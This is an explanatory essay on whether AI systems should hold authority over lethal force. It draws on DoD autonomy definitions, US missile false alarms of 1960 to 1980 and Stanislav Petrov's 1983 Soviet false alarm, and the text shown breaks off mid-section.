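# Whether an AI system should ever hold authority over lethal force: from the Petrov false alarm to autonomous weapons and nuclear command

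## The steps from warning to firing, and what a machine may be allowed to decide

Armed forces use software to detect attacks, sort possible targets and, in some weapons, fire. An AI system has authority over lethal force if it can start an attack without a person's further approval, rather than only warn, advise or aim. The question of whether it should ever have that authority applies to a weapon that hits one vehicle as well as to the missiles of a nuclear arsenal. People who want a human being between the machine and the weapon often cite Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet duty officer who in September 1983 correctly judged a computer's report of an American missile attack to be false.

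### From the sensor to the weapon

The process from warning to attack has five steps. A sensor detects something, software classifies it, an officer assesses the result, a leader or commander authorises a response, and a crew or a weapon carries it out. In a nuclear crisis the sequence might take half an hour and run through several command centres. When a warship defends itself against an incoming missile, the sequence takes seconds, and one operator may act as both officer and commander.

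Machines already do most of the detecting. This gives them more influence than it seems to, because software has to pick a missile out of the background and no person ever sees what it discards. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) quotes at length a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, but cautions that later orders may have replaced it. The instruction distinguishes detection (finding a launch amid noise such as aurora or solar glare), discrimination (working out whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its interests) and notification of the command centres. Commanders can tune each step to miss fewer events at the risk of more false reports, or the reverse, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

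Where to set that threshold is a policy choice, and the US military sets it differently for different users. Warnings of short-range missiles go out to troops in the field as fast as possible, and commanders accept more false reports for the sake of speed because the troops mainly need to take cover. Warnings that might lead a president to use nuclear weapons have to be unambiguous. Software with a fixed threshold applies a choice that people made beforehand, whereas software that could move the threshold would be making that choice itself.

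The officer then assesses the warning. American warning teams rate their confidence that an attack is under way as none, medium or high, according to Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*. If software produced this rating and sent it straight to the leader, it would have no authority over force, but the leader would be relying on an assessment that nobody had questioned. In peacetime, operators who send out the short-range warnings must take two separate actions to release a report, so that they do not send one by accident. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce this to a single action, which removes the safeguard when a mistaken report could do the most harm.

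Authority over lethal force lies at the fourth step. According to a Congressional Research Service brief on launch authority, only the US president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the generals who advise the president nor Congress can overrule the order. A machine would hold this authority if it could give the order, or if it could act at a later step without one.

A missile that steers itself to the place a crew has chosen only carries out a decision. Crews do more than execute, because they also check that the order carries the right authentication codes. People make mistakes at this stage too. Blair, a former launch officer, knew of an exercise in which STRATCOM retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, describe the standard for the whole system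 as "always/never". It must always be able to carry out a president's order, and it must never allow a launch without one or by accident. Automatic execution would help meet the first requirement, but it would also remove people who might notice a breach of the second.

### Degrees of machine power and the words for them

In its most limited role, a machine filters data for a person to read. It may also raise an alarm, or recommend a target or a response. Software that does these things is called a decision-support system, and a person still decides what to do. A machine has more authority if it starts an attack unless a person stops it, and more still if it starts an attack that no person can stop.

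A machine begins to have authority when it can start an attack unless someone intervenes, because the attack will then go ahead if the operator hesitates or loses the radio link. A system that only recommends an attack would not act in either case.

The usual vocabulary for this speaks of a loop. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot engage a target until a person has selected it and authorised the attack. A human is *on the loop* when the system can select and engage targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. When nobody can step in, the human is *out of the loop*. The best-known official definitions, in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a policy directive, contain none of these phrases. They run as follows:

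- An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".
- A *human-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon whose operators can intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected.

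The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on these weapons matches the semi-autonomous class to "in the loop", the supervised class to "on the loop" and full autonomy to "out of the loop". The match is useful but rough. Under the directive, a supervised weapon can still be autonomous, as *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* pointed out early on. That paper came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which had called for a broad ban. Remote control alone does not make a weapon autonomous, because a pilot flying a drone from another continent still makes the decisions, as a National Defense University article on terminology explains.

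The semi-autonomous class is wider than its name suggests. The directive allows such a weapon to find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and home in, as long as a person decides which targets to engage. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the class to today's precision-guided weapons. Gubrud (2015) considered it a gap in the policy, because the directive's special certification requirement did not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, including those meant to kill people. Both descriptions can be true, because an operator who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks on the first entry of a software-generated list have both formally selected a target.

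Supervision can become nominal in the same way, as when a person has only two seconds to veto an attack. Human Rights Watch (2013) therefore counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is technically on the loop but supervision is so limited that the human is in effect out of the loop.

Much of the public debate also misstates the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) credits the department with a 2012 definition under which a person must both select the target and authorise the engagement. That wording does not appear in the directive. Under its definition, a person selects the target, but the weapon may time the shot. Nor does the directive require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out.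 The 2023 edition changed only one word of the central definition, dropping "human" before "operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it still defines an operator as a person.

The directive covers only weapons, so decision-support software falls outside these categories. A program that recommends targets for ordinary aircraft to bomb is not an autonomous weapon under the directive, even if people rarely reject its advice. The directive does not cover the computers of a missile warning centre either.

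### What satellites and radars see

Nuclear early warning relies on two kinds of sensor. The first is the infrared satellite, which detects the bright exhaust plume of a ballistic missile. The plume lasts only while the engines burn, during the boost phase at the start of the flight, which Blair puts at four to seven minutes. American satellites can report a launch about one minute after it happens. When two of them detect the same plume from different angles, they can fix its position in three dimensions and characterise the missile better. But infrared sensors also respond to other sources of heat and light, including aircraft afterburners and the sun.

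Radars send out radio waves and measure the echo from the object itself. They can track a missile after its engines stop, through the long middle part of its flight, and computers can use its path to predict where it will land. The United States keeps its main warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. A ground radar cannot detect a missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. In Blair's account of an attack from Russia, the radars detect the missiles ten to fifteen minutes after launch.

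*Dual phenomenology* is the rule that both satellite infrared sensors and radar must confirm an attack. It works because the two depend on different physics. Sunlight that looks like a rocket plume to an infrared detector returns no radar echo, and a radar fault does not affect the satellite's sensor. STRATCOM's instruction measures the coverage of its warning system by the ability to detect launches in both ways. The rule protects much less well against errors in computers or communication lines that both reports pass through.

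### The minutes that remain

A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that, according to the Congressional Research Service brief. The Nuclear Threat Initiative puts the American procedure for launching a reply at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. With a 30-minute flight, that leaves at most 28 or 18 minutes for warning and decision together. Blair's reconstruction of an attack by land-based missiles shows how that time would be spent. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) shares the warning work with NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command.

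| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the plume |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM report their confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call advisers into a conference |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, and warning teams confirm the attack |
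| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the codes, unlock their missiles and send the launch signals |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The president has about seven minutes to decide, and the radar confirmation arrives during that time, in the worst case two minutes before the decision. In a submarine attack with a flight time of 15 minutes, the warheads would land while the president was still deliberating.

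These minutes matter so much because of *launch on warning*, the practice of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Missiles in silos cannot move, and an enemy knows where they are, so a country that waits may lose them. But a launched missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be called back. Declassified American records published by the National Security Archive (2019) show that officials worried about this from the beginning. A National Security Council study from the years of the "missile gap" controversy found it "questionable" that American doctrine would permit the launch of "irrecallable" missiles on a warning system's signal alone.

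The United States still built in the option to launch on warning. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, believed that the mere possibility of a prompt launch would make an attack on American silos unattractive. William Odom of the White House staff argued in 1979 that the warning systems were not good enough to rely on, and that the American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos anyway. President Reagan's policy was to avoid depending irrevocably on launch on warning, while leaving Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would use it. There is much less evidence about Moscow's plans, but Blair argued that launch on warning became central to the Soviet and then the Russian posture, and President Putin's remarks in October 2018 suggest the same.

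No rule requires an American president to fire on warning. The Council on Foreign Relations, setting out the case for the present posture, notes that enough American forces would survive a first attack to retaliate. Defenders of the option to launch on warning also argue that a president would be unlikely to read an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Critics reply that having the option puts pressure on the president. A president who waits gains better evidence, including reports from sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

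The case for handing the decision to a machine rests largely on speed. By Blair's figures, a machine that waited for the radars and then decided at once would save two to seven minutes, and three to five more if it also replaced the war room and the crews. To save much more, it would have to act on the satellites alone, which means giving up dual phenomenology. A government that wants more time can also give up launch on warning, at some risk to its silos.

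### Reliability and authority

Arguments about giving machines authority over lethal force tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether machines are reliable enough today to be trusted with the decision to attack. Tests and accident records help answer this, and the answer may differ between a ship's gun and a nuclear arsenal, or change with new software. The second is whether machines should hold this authority however reliable they become.

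The Congressional Research Service's 2026 primer lists objections of both kinds. Operational risk belongs to the first question. Accountability belongs at least partly to the second, because even if a weapon never malfunctioned, it would still be unclear who answers for the people it killed. The American government's main reply, in a 2018 white paper that the primer quotes, is that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians. If that is correct, it is a strong answer to the first question, but a person could accept it in full and still refuse machines the authority to kill. It is also possible to think today's systems far too unreliable and be willing to grant that authority to better ones.

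## False missile warnings in the United States, 1960 to 1980

Between 1960 and 1980, the American missile warning system falsely reported a Soviet attack several times. Declassified papers show what the screens displayed, what had failed and how officers found out, in unusual detail for the later alarms. Popular retellings often differ from these papers.

### The moon over Thule, October 1960

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the US Air Force began building the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a chain of radars meant to give at least 15 minutes' notice of an attack across the Arctic. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command history, the first station, at Thule in Greenland, reached its initial operating capability on 1 October 1960 with four fixed search radars. The plans also included tracking radars, which were meant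 partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force had left them out of the first phase to save money and did not start building one at Thule until that month.

On 5 October the station detected the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet attack to NORAD. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the reported certainty as 99.9 per cent. The radar worked in the sense that a large object was coming over the horizon where Soviet missiles would have appeared. The moon is more than 80 times farther away than the radar's range of about 2,500 nautical miles, but a pulse radar can mistake a late echo of one pulse for the prompt echo of a later one, which makes a distant object seem close. The Air Force had required BMEWS to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects, but nobody had considered the moon.

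The reaction at NORAD is poorly documented. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on an official study from 1975, states that people quickly understood the report to be false. In some of the accounts that Wright compared, officers calmly checked the system, and in others they nearly panicked. Retellings add further details. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says NORAD went to its maximum alert level and credits this to the Union of Concerned Scientists, but Wright's article for that organisation mentions no alert level. A 1973 book quoted by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace archive, describes scrambled aircraft, fuelled missiles and twenty minutes of uncertainty. These details deserve little weight without a document from the time to support them.

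The same caution applies to the most appealing part of the story. Today I Found Out's *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* reports that Roy Slemon, NORAD's Canadian deputy commander, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was. Slemon learned that he was at the United Nations in New York and reasoned that Moscow would not attack the country its leader was visiting. If this is accurate, he settled the matter with information that radar could not have supplied. Scientists found a reliable fix for the moon echoes within weeks.

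### How officers assessed a warning

By the late 1970s NORAD's computers, inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, gathered the data from satellites and radars and sent the results to three other command posts. One was the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and the land-based missiles. The others were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate site in Maryland. When data looked threatening or ambiguous, the four posts held a formal conference. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, an inquiry for the Senate Armed Services Committee, described three levels:

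- In a *missile display conference*, the duty officers at the four posts evaluate the data. It ends when NORAD's commander judges whether there is a threat to North America.
- A *threat assessment conference* brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They work out the nature of the threat and direct the first steps to help American forces survive it.
- A *missile attack conference* brings in all senior personnel, including the president.

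The senators also counted the conferences over eighteen months.

| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Officers held the 3,703 routine conferences when a sensor had picked up something other than a threatening or ambiguous launch, or when operators had moved or reconfigured a sensor, so these were not false alarms. The 147 conferences on possible threats, about two a week, are closer to what most people mean by an alarm. Separately, NORAD thought that computer and communications faults produced false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of them before June 1980.

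Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). In mid-March 1980 Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands in an exercise. Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) reported to Brzezinski that one missile's possible impact area included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Faults in NORAD's own equipment caused the other two conferences.

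### Test data on live screens, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a mass Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles by the National Security Archive's count. It looked real because the data came from software written to simulate such an attack. NORAD was testing its new 427M computer system on the machines that also processed live warnings, and the simulated data appeared on the live display.

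NORAD's inquiry did not establish that anyone had loaded a tape by mistake, which is the usual explanation for the alarm. Its review board, which worked much like an aircraft accident inquiry, spent four months on the case. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), then told the Air Force chief of staff that testers could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. A tape may well have been involved, since a State Department cable to NATO allies attributed the alarm to the transmission of part of a test tape. Pentagon briefings gave reporters the tape story at the time, but the National Security Archive calls it a distortion. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes the alarm to a technician who inserted a training tape, and UPI (2019) describes the cause as a missile launch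 drill.

NORAD launched ten fighters. The national emergency airborne command post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defence secretary. Bomber crews manned their aircraft, and crews of land-based Minuteman missiles received preliminary launch warnings, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on "full alert", but the *New York Times*, as cited by Gulf News, reported a low-level alert at the missile bases.

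The error came to light because neither the satellites nor the radars showed an attack. The radar sites confirmed this when NORAD contacted them. By the newspaper's account, officials decided after six minutes that there was no danger. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had thought almost from the start that it was very probably a false alarm.

### The faulty chip, May and June 1980

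The next fault first appeared on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, but nobody acted on it. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes this episode and the two longer ones that followed.

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the number soon jumped to 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, but within two minutes SAC ordered its bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because a real attack would leave the aircraft very little time to escape. The screen then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based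 missiles. After another six minutes, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 more that had supposedly already landed.

The Pentagon's duty officer convened a missile display conference and then raised it to a threat assessment conference. By then all the command posts believed the data were false. Hart and Goldwater found that he raised the level to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The threat assessment conference led Pacific Command to ready its airborne command post. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed up for several hours. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

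NORAD itself set off the alarm of 6 June. Its engineers ran the system in the same configuration as on 3 June to try to reproduce the fault, and that afternoon they succeeded. SAC's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A software change meant to catch the error had failed to stop it. SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. Sources disagree on whether the alarm led to a threat assessment conference, the level above a missile display conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, lists one for that day. Hart and Goldwater list none, Brown's memo mentions only a missile display conference, and the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), which Odom wrote the same day, also puts the alarm below the threat assessment level.

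Investigators traced the false numbers to a 46-cent chip in a multiplexer, a device that put NORAD's results into messages for the other posts. To check that the lines worked, NORAD constantly sent messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed the false attack, but NORAD had no way to see what it was sending to the other posts. The chip is the most likely cause, but this is unproven because NORAD could not make it fail again in tests, as Brown told Carter in July.

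According to Hart and Goldwater, three observations showed that the warning was false. The sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts did not develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts' displays differed. Officers could make the comparison with the sensors, on which dual phenomenology depends, because the satellites and the Pave Paws radars, which watched for submarine-launched missiles, sent data directly to all four posts and not only through NORAD. Those reports appeared on the same boards as NORAD's messages. BMEWS data went only to NORAD, so SAC could check the 2,020 land-based missiles on its screen only against the satellite data and what NORAD told it.

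The most famous story about these alarms may be misdated. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the president, Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dated the calls to 9 November 1979, while Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. Gates's mention of exercise tapes points to November, but the hour and the figure of 2,200, with its twos and zeros, fit June better. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) summarises a report that nobody had thought the November alarm urgent enough to notify top officials, which may have been true if the calls came in June.

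### What the inquiries found and what changed

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the false data correctly and only they could order any action. But GAO wrote that the false messages "nearly caused an international crisis". In a memo, Brown assured Carter that the safeguards would prevent any offensive action based on false information, but he also called the situation very serious, admitted that his confidence in the computers had weakened further, and recommended making the repairs with as little publicity as possible.

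The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that the same errors could have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. He also argued that officials blamed computer chips and individuals for flaws in the design of the command system. Moscow's reaction was a further danger. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". When journalists asked in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert by declaring their own, a US defence official could say only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

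GAO attributed the 427M system's problems to poor management. Eight contractors and four Air Force offices had shared the work, and the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use standard military computers that were not powerful enough for the task. The system was five years late. GAO later testified that the Air Force had accepted it despite its deficiencies in September 1979, two months before the first of these failures. Hart and Goldwater had suspected that procurement rules were holding back better equipment, but GAO found no link between those rules and the false alarms. It blamed the alarms on faulty operating procedures and too few checks on outgoing messages. Before November 1979, NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. After the alarm, the Air Force spent $16 million on a test centre away from the mountain.

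The Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980) records that after 6 June NORAD stopped using 427M as its main source of warnings for other commands and for a time relied on a backup computer with different hardware and software. The line-check messages no longer looked like attack warnings. NORAD gained a display of the messages it was sending, and its commander now had to release every outgoing warning. SAC's duty officers had previously alerted the crews at any sign of attack, but under most conditions they now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor reports first. These measures dealt with the known causes, but GAO still reported in 1985 that "the false events have not stopped".

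Officers caught each of these errors by checking something the faulty part did not control, such as the raw sensor reports, another post's screen or, if the Thule story is right, Khrushchev's travels. Sometimes the expected order of events was enough. In June 1978, a computer error at one radar led to a seven-minute threat assessment conference, but Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, noted that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the start because that radar came near the end of the warning sequence.

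Software can make some of these comparisons too. After June 1980 NORAD added programs that checked whether each outgoing message matched the data that had gone into it, a check that would have caught the stray twos. Such a program catches only the kinds of fault its designers anticipated, and the designers at Thule had not anticipated radar echoes from the moon. Hart and Goldwater similarly doubted that any checklist for officers could cover every case, and they asked whether officers busy tracing stray data would have recognised a real attack that came just after it.

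## Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite control centre, correctly judged the reports to be false. Several other parts of the story are less certain. According to *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025), hardly any documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available, so historians work from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Their accounts of this night depend heavily on interviews Petrov gave years later.

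### Soviet fears of a first strike

By 1983 Soviet leaders believed that the United States might be preparing a surprise nuclear attack. NATO planned to deploy 108 American Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, along with cruise missiles, in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles. A Pershing could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within ten minutes. Since 1981 Soviet agents abroad had been looking for signs of an impending attack under Operation RYaN. Over the same period, American bombers had repeatedly flown straight at Soviet airspace and turned away at the last moment.

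On 1 September 1983 the Soviet military shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet that had strayed into Soviet airspace. All 269 people on board died, including a member of the US Congress. Petrov's alarm came 25 days later. Accounts of the alarm often mention NATO's Able Archer exercise, which took place in November, although preparations for it were already worrying Moscow.

### Oko's early faults

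The satellite system was called Oko, the Russian word for "eye". Soviet planners had drafted it in 1972 as one layer of a warning network that also included radars around the edge of the country. It monitored only the land-based missile fields in the United States, so it could not have detected a Pershing launched from West Germany or a missile launched from a submarine.

Oko went on combat duty in 1982 after a poor start. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) reconstructs this period largely from orbital data and Russian military publications. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that destroyed it if it lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 were lost that way before the designers removed the charges in 1983. The military accepted the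 system for limited service in 1978, a year in which it never had more than two working satellites in orbit. Until 1981 the satellites could not see the operational missile bases from their orbits and were probably watching test launches from California.

The Soviet early-warning constellation reached seven satellites in 1982, enough to cover the American missile fields around the clock. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) reports nine in orbit on the night of the alarm, but the launch table in Podvig's later history lists only seven working satellites. A replacement had failed to reach its proper orbit in July 1983, and another satellite had destroyed itself in August.

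The software was unreliable too. Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the missile defence units of the Soviet Air Defence Forces, described these problems in a Russian military history journal in 1993. Podvig, drawing on Votintsev's articles, writes that spacecraft malfunctions and software problems plagued the programme and continued after the system entered service. Petrov therefore had good reason to distrust the system before the alarm sounded.

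### The night at Serpukhov-15

The control centre, Serpukhov-15, stood about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow and received the satellites' images in real time. Petrov, who was 44, had trained as an engineer and in the early 1970s had joined the organisation that oversaw the new warning system. His centre had to validate any warning from the satellites before forwarding it to the main early-warning command centre.

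Shortly after midnight a klaxon sounded, and the system reported a single launch from the United States. Petrov later said that the signal had passed through 30 layers of verification and that the computers had given the warning their highest reliability rating. He had never seen such an alarm outside a drill.

According to Podvig, Petrov looked for visual confirmation of the launch and evidently found none. He probably relied on smaller telescopes that the satellites carried beside the main infrared one. These most likely gave operators a wide view of the Earth in infrared and visible light, which they used as a second source of information. This check was useful because a person looked at the picture directly, but the picture still came from the same satellites.

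The system then reported four more launches, bringing the total to five. Soviet alarms had separate categories for a single target, a group of targets and a massive launch, so five missiles would presumably have counted as a group. Petrov decided there was no attack.

Accounts differ on whom Petrov told, and when. In Geoffrey Forden's account for PBS, he refused to pass the alert to his superiors. In Podvig's, he reported to a higher command centre that the alarm was false, and Votintsev is said to have been the first to hear that report. Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, because Petrov's recollections suggest that the staff were calling him for more information. These accounts are compatible if Petrov declined to report an attack but did report a false alarm. It is still unclear whether he first reported after one launch or after five.

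The claim in many retellings that Petrov disobeyed orders is doubtful, because his centre's job was to validate the satellites' warnings, which included rejecting bad ones. Petrov did think, though, that the decision depended on who was on duty. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who would have followed their instructions and reported a launch. He credited his own decision to his civilian training.

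### Sunlight on high cloud

American warning satellites looked down at the whole face of the Earth, so their sensors had to distinguish a missile from cloud, snow and sunlit ground. Soviet designers pointed their satellites sideways, at the Earth's edge, so that a missile would stand out against the black of space once it had climbed five or ten miles.

To get this view, the satellites flew in Molniya orbits, long ellipses that took them from about 600 kilometres above the Southern Hemisphere to about 39,700 kilometres above the Northern. Each satellite circled the Earth twice a day and moved slowly near its highest point. From high above northern Europe, it could watch the American missile fields across the Arctic at a grazing angle. This worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the rising missile. Each satellite was in position for about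 six hours a day, so the system needed at least four to keep a continuous watch.

Designers often choose such a view when their sensors aren't good enough to look straight down, and this was part of the Soviet reasoning. Podvig adds two practical reasons. A satellite that stayed over the Americas would have been out of sight of any ground station on Soviet territory, and the early satellites wore out too quickly to justify the cost of launching them into a high geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator.

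The grazing view also had a safety purpose. Sunlight reflected from cloud or snow had to cross a long stretch of atmosphere to reach the satellite, and the air absorbed much of the infrared light on the way. On the night of the alarm this protection failed. Forden and colleagues reconstruct the failure in these steps:

1. The satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, above northern Europe. It was night there and daytime in Montana, where Malmstrom Air Force Base had the main field of American intercontinental missiles.
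2. It was a few days after the autumn equinox, when the sun, the missile field and the satellite could fall into line.
3. There were scattered clouds high above Malmstrom. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but in this alignment they acted as mirrors and sent far more of it towards the satellite.
4. Because the clouds were so high, there was less air above them to absorb the light.
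5. The infrared sensor received light about as bright as a missile's exhaust, and the system reported a launch. As other clouds began to reflect the sun, it reported more.

The three authors call this explanation a guess. In his 2002 history, Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight, but he was one of the three and refers readers to a later analysis by Forden, so his account is hardly independent confirmation. Sunlight is the accepted cause, and it fits the time of year and the geometry. It is less certain which satellite was involved and where the clouds were, and some retellings put them over North Dakota.

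The designers had taken some account of sunlight. They planned nine orbital paths, more than twice the minimum, largely so that several satellites could watch the same missile fields at once and the sun would be less likely to blind them all. But the system did not reach nine satellites until 1987. The designers also seem to have thought of glare mainly as something that could hide a launch, whereas in September 1983 it caused the system to report launches that had not happened.

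In the spring of 1984 the Soviet Union placed a warning satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, which let operators compare two views of the missile fields. The new satellite was the same type as the others and viewed the fields at the same grazing angle, so reflections could also trigger false alarms from it. But it viewed them from a different direction, and the sun could not line up with both views at once, so a reflection that affected one satellite would not affect the other.

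In his account for PBS, Forden suggests that the Soviet Union launched these satellites only to gain the second angle. That is less clear because Soviet officials had registered the position over the Atlantic with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981, two years before the alarm, as part of the plan for a more advanced generation of satellites. The false alarm may explain why they put an old-model satellite there in 1984 instead of waiting for the new ones, which were years late. Engineers also changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections.

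### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that it showed only five missiles. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive, designed to overwhelm Soviet forces in a single blow. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later. He was relying on a judgement about American strategy that his screens could not have supplied. He was also lucky that the clouds produced only five false launches. If they had produced hundreds, he would have concluded by the same reasoning that the attack was real. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might then have launched its missiles by mistake.

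Petrov gave other reasons when David Hoffman interviewed him in 1999 for the *Washington Post* article "I Had a Funny Feeling in My Gut". The system was new, and he did not yet fully trust it. Ground radars had also found nothing to support the warning, even after several minutes. Elsewhere he said that the signal had passed through 30 layers of verification suspiciously fast.

The radars' failure to detect any missiles is much weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. A missile from Montana would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning. The radars therefore could not have detected a real missile until about 15 minutes after its launch, and the four missiles that followed would have appeared even later.

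Petrov made his decision well before radar could have helped him. Forden estimates that the whole alarm probably lasted less than ten minutes. During that time the radar screens would have been empty whether or not missiles were on their way. Empty screens would have been strong evidence of a false alarm only after a quarter of an hour.

Even then, five missiles might have been hard for radar to detect. *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) describes gaps in the Soviet radar network to the north and north-west. A large radar at Pechora, which faced north over the Arctic, did not begin operating until 1984. Soviet planners had built the network to detect a massive attack, not an isolated launch or a small strike. They tolerated the gaps because at least some of the radars were bound to detect a massive one.

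In 1979 and 1980, American officers could check a false display against satellite and radar reports within minutes. Petrov could not make such a check in time. He had to judge from the lack of visual confirmation, the unusual number of missiles and his knowledge of the system's faults. These made a false alarm the more likely explanation but did not prove it, and he said in 2013 that he had never been sure.

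### Whether the alarm could have led to a strike

Petrov had no authority to launch anything. His duty was to assess the satellite data and report to his superiors, and the top leadership would have decided how to respond. His importance therefore depends on what those leaders would have done if he had reported the attack as real.

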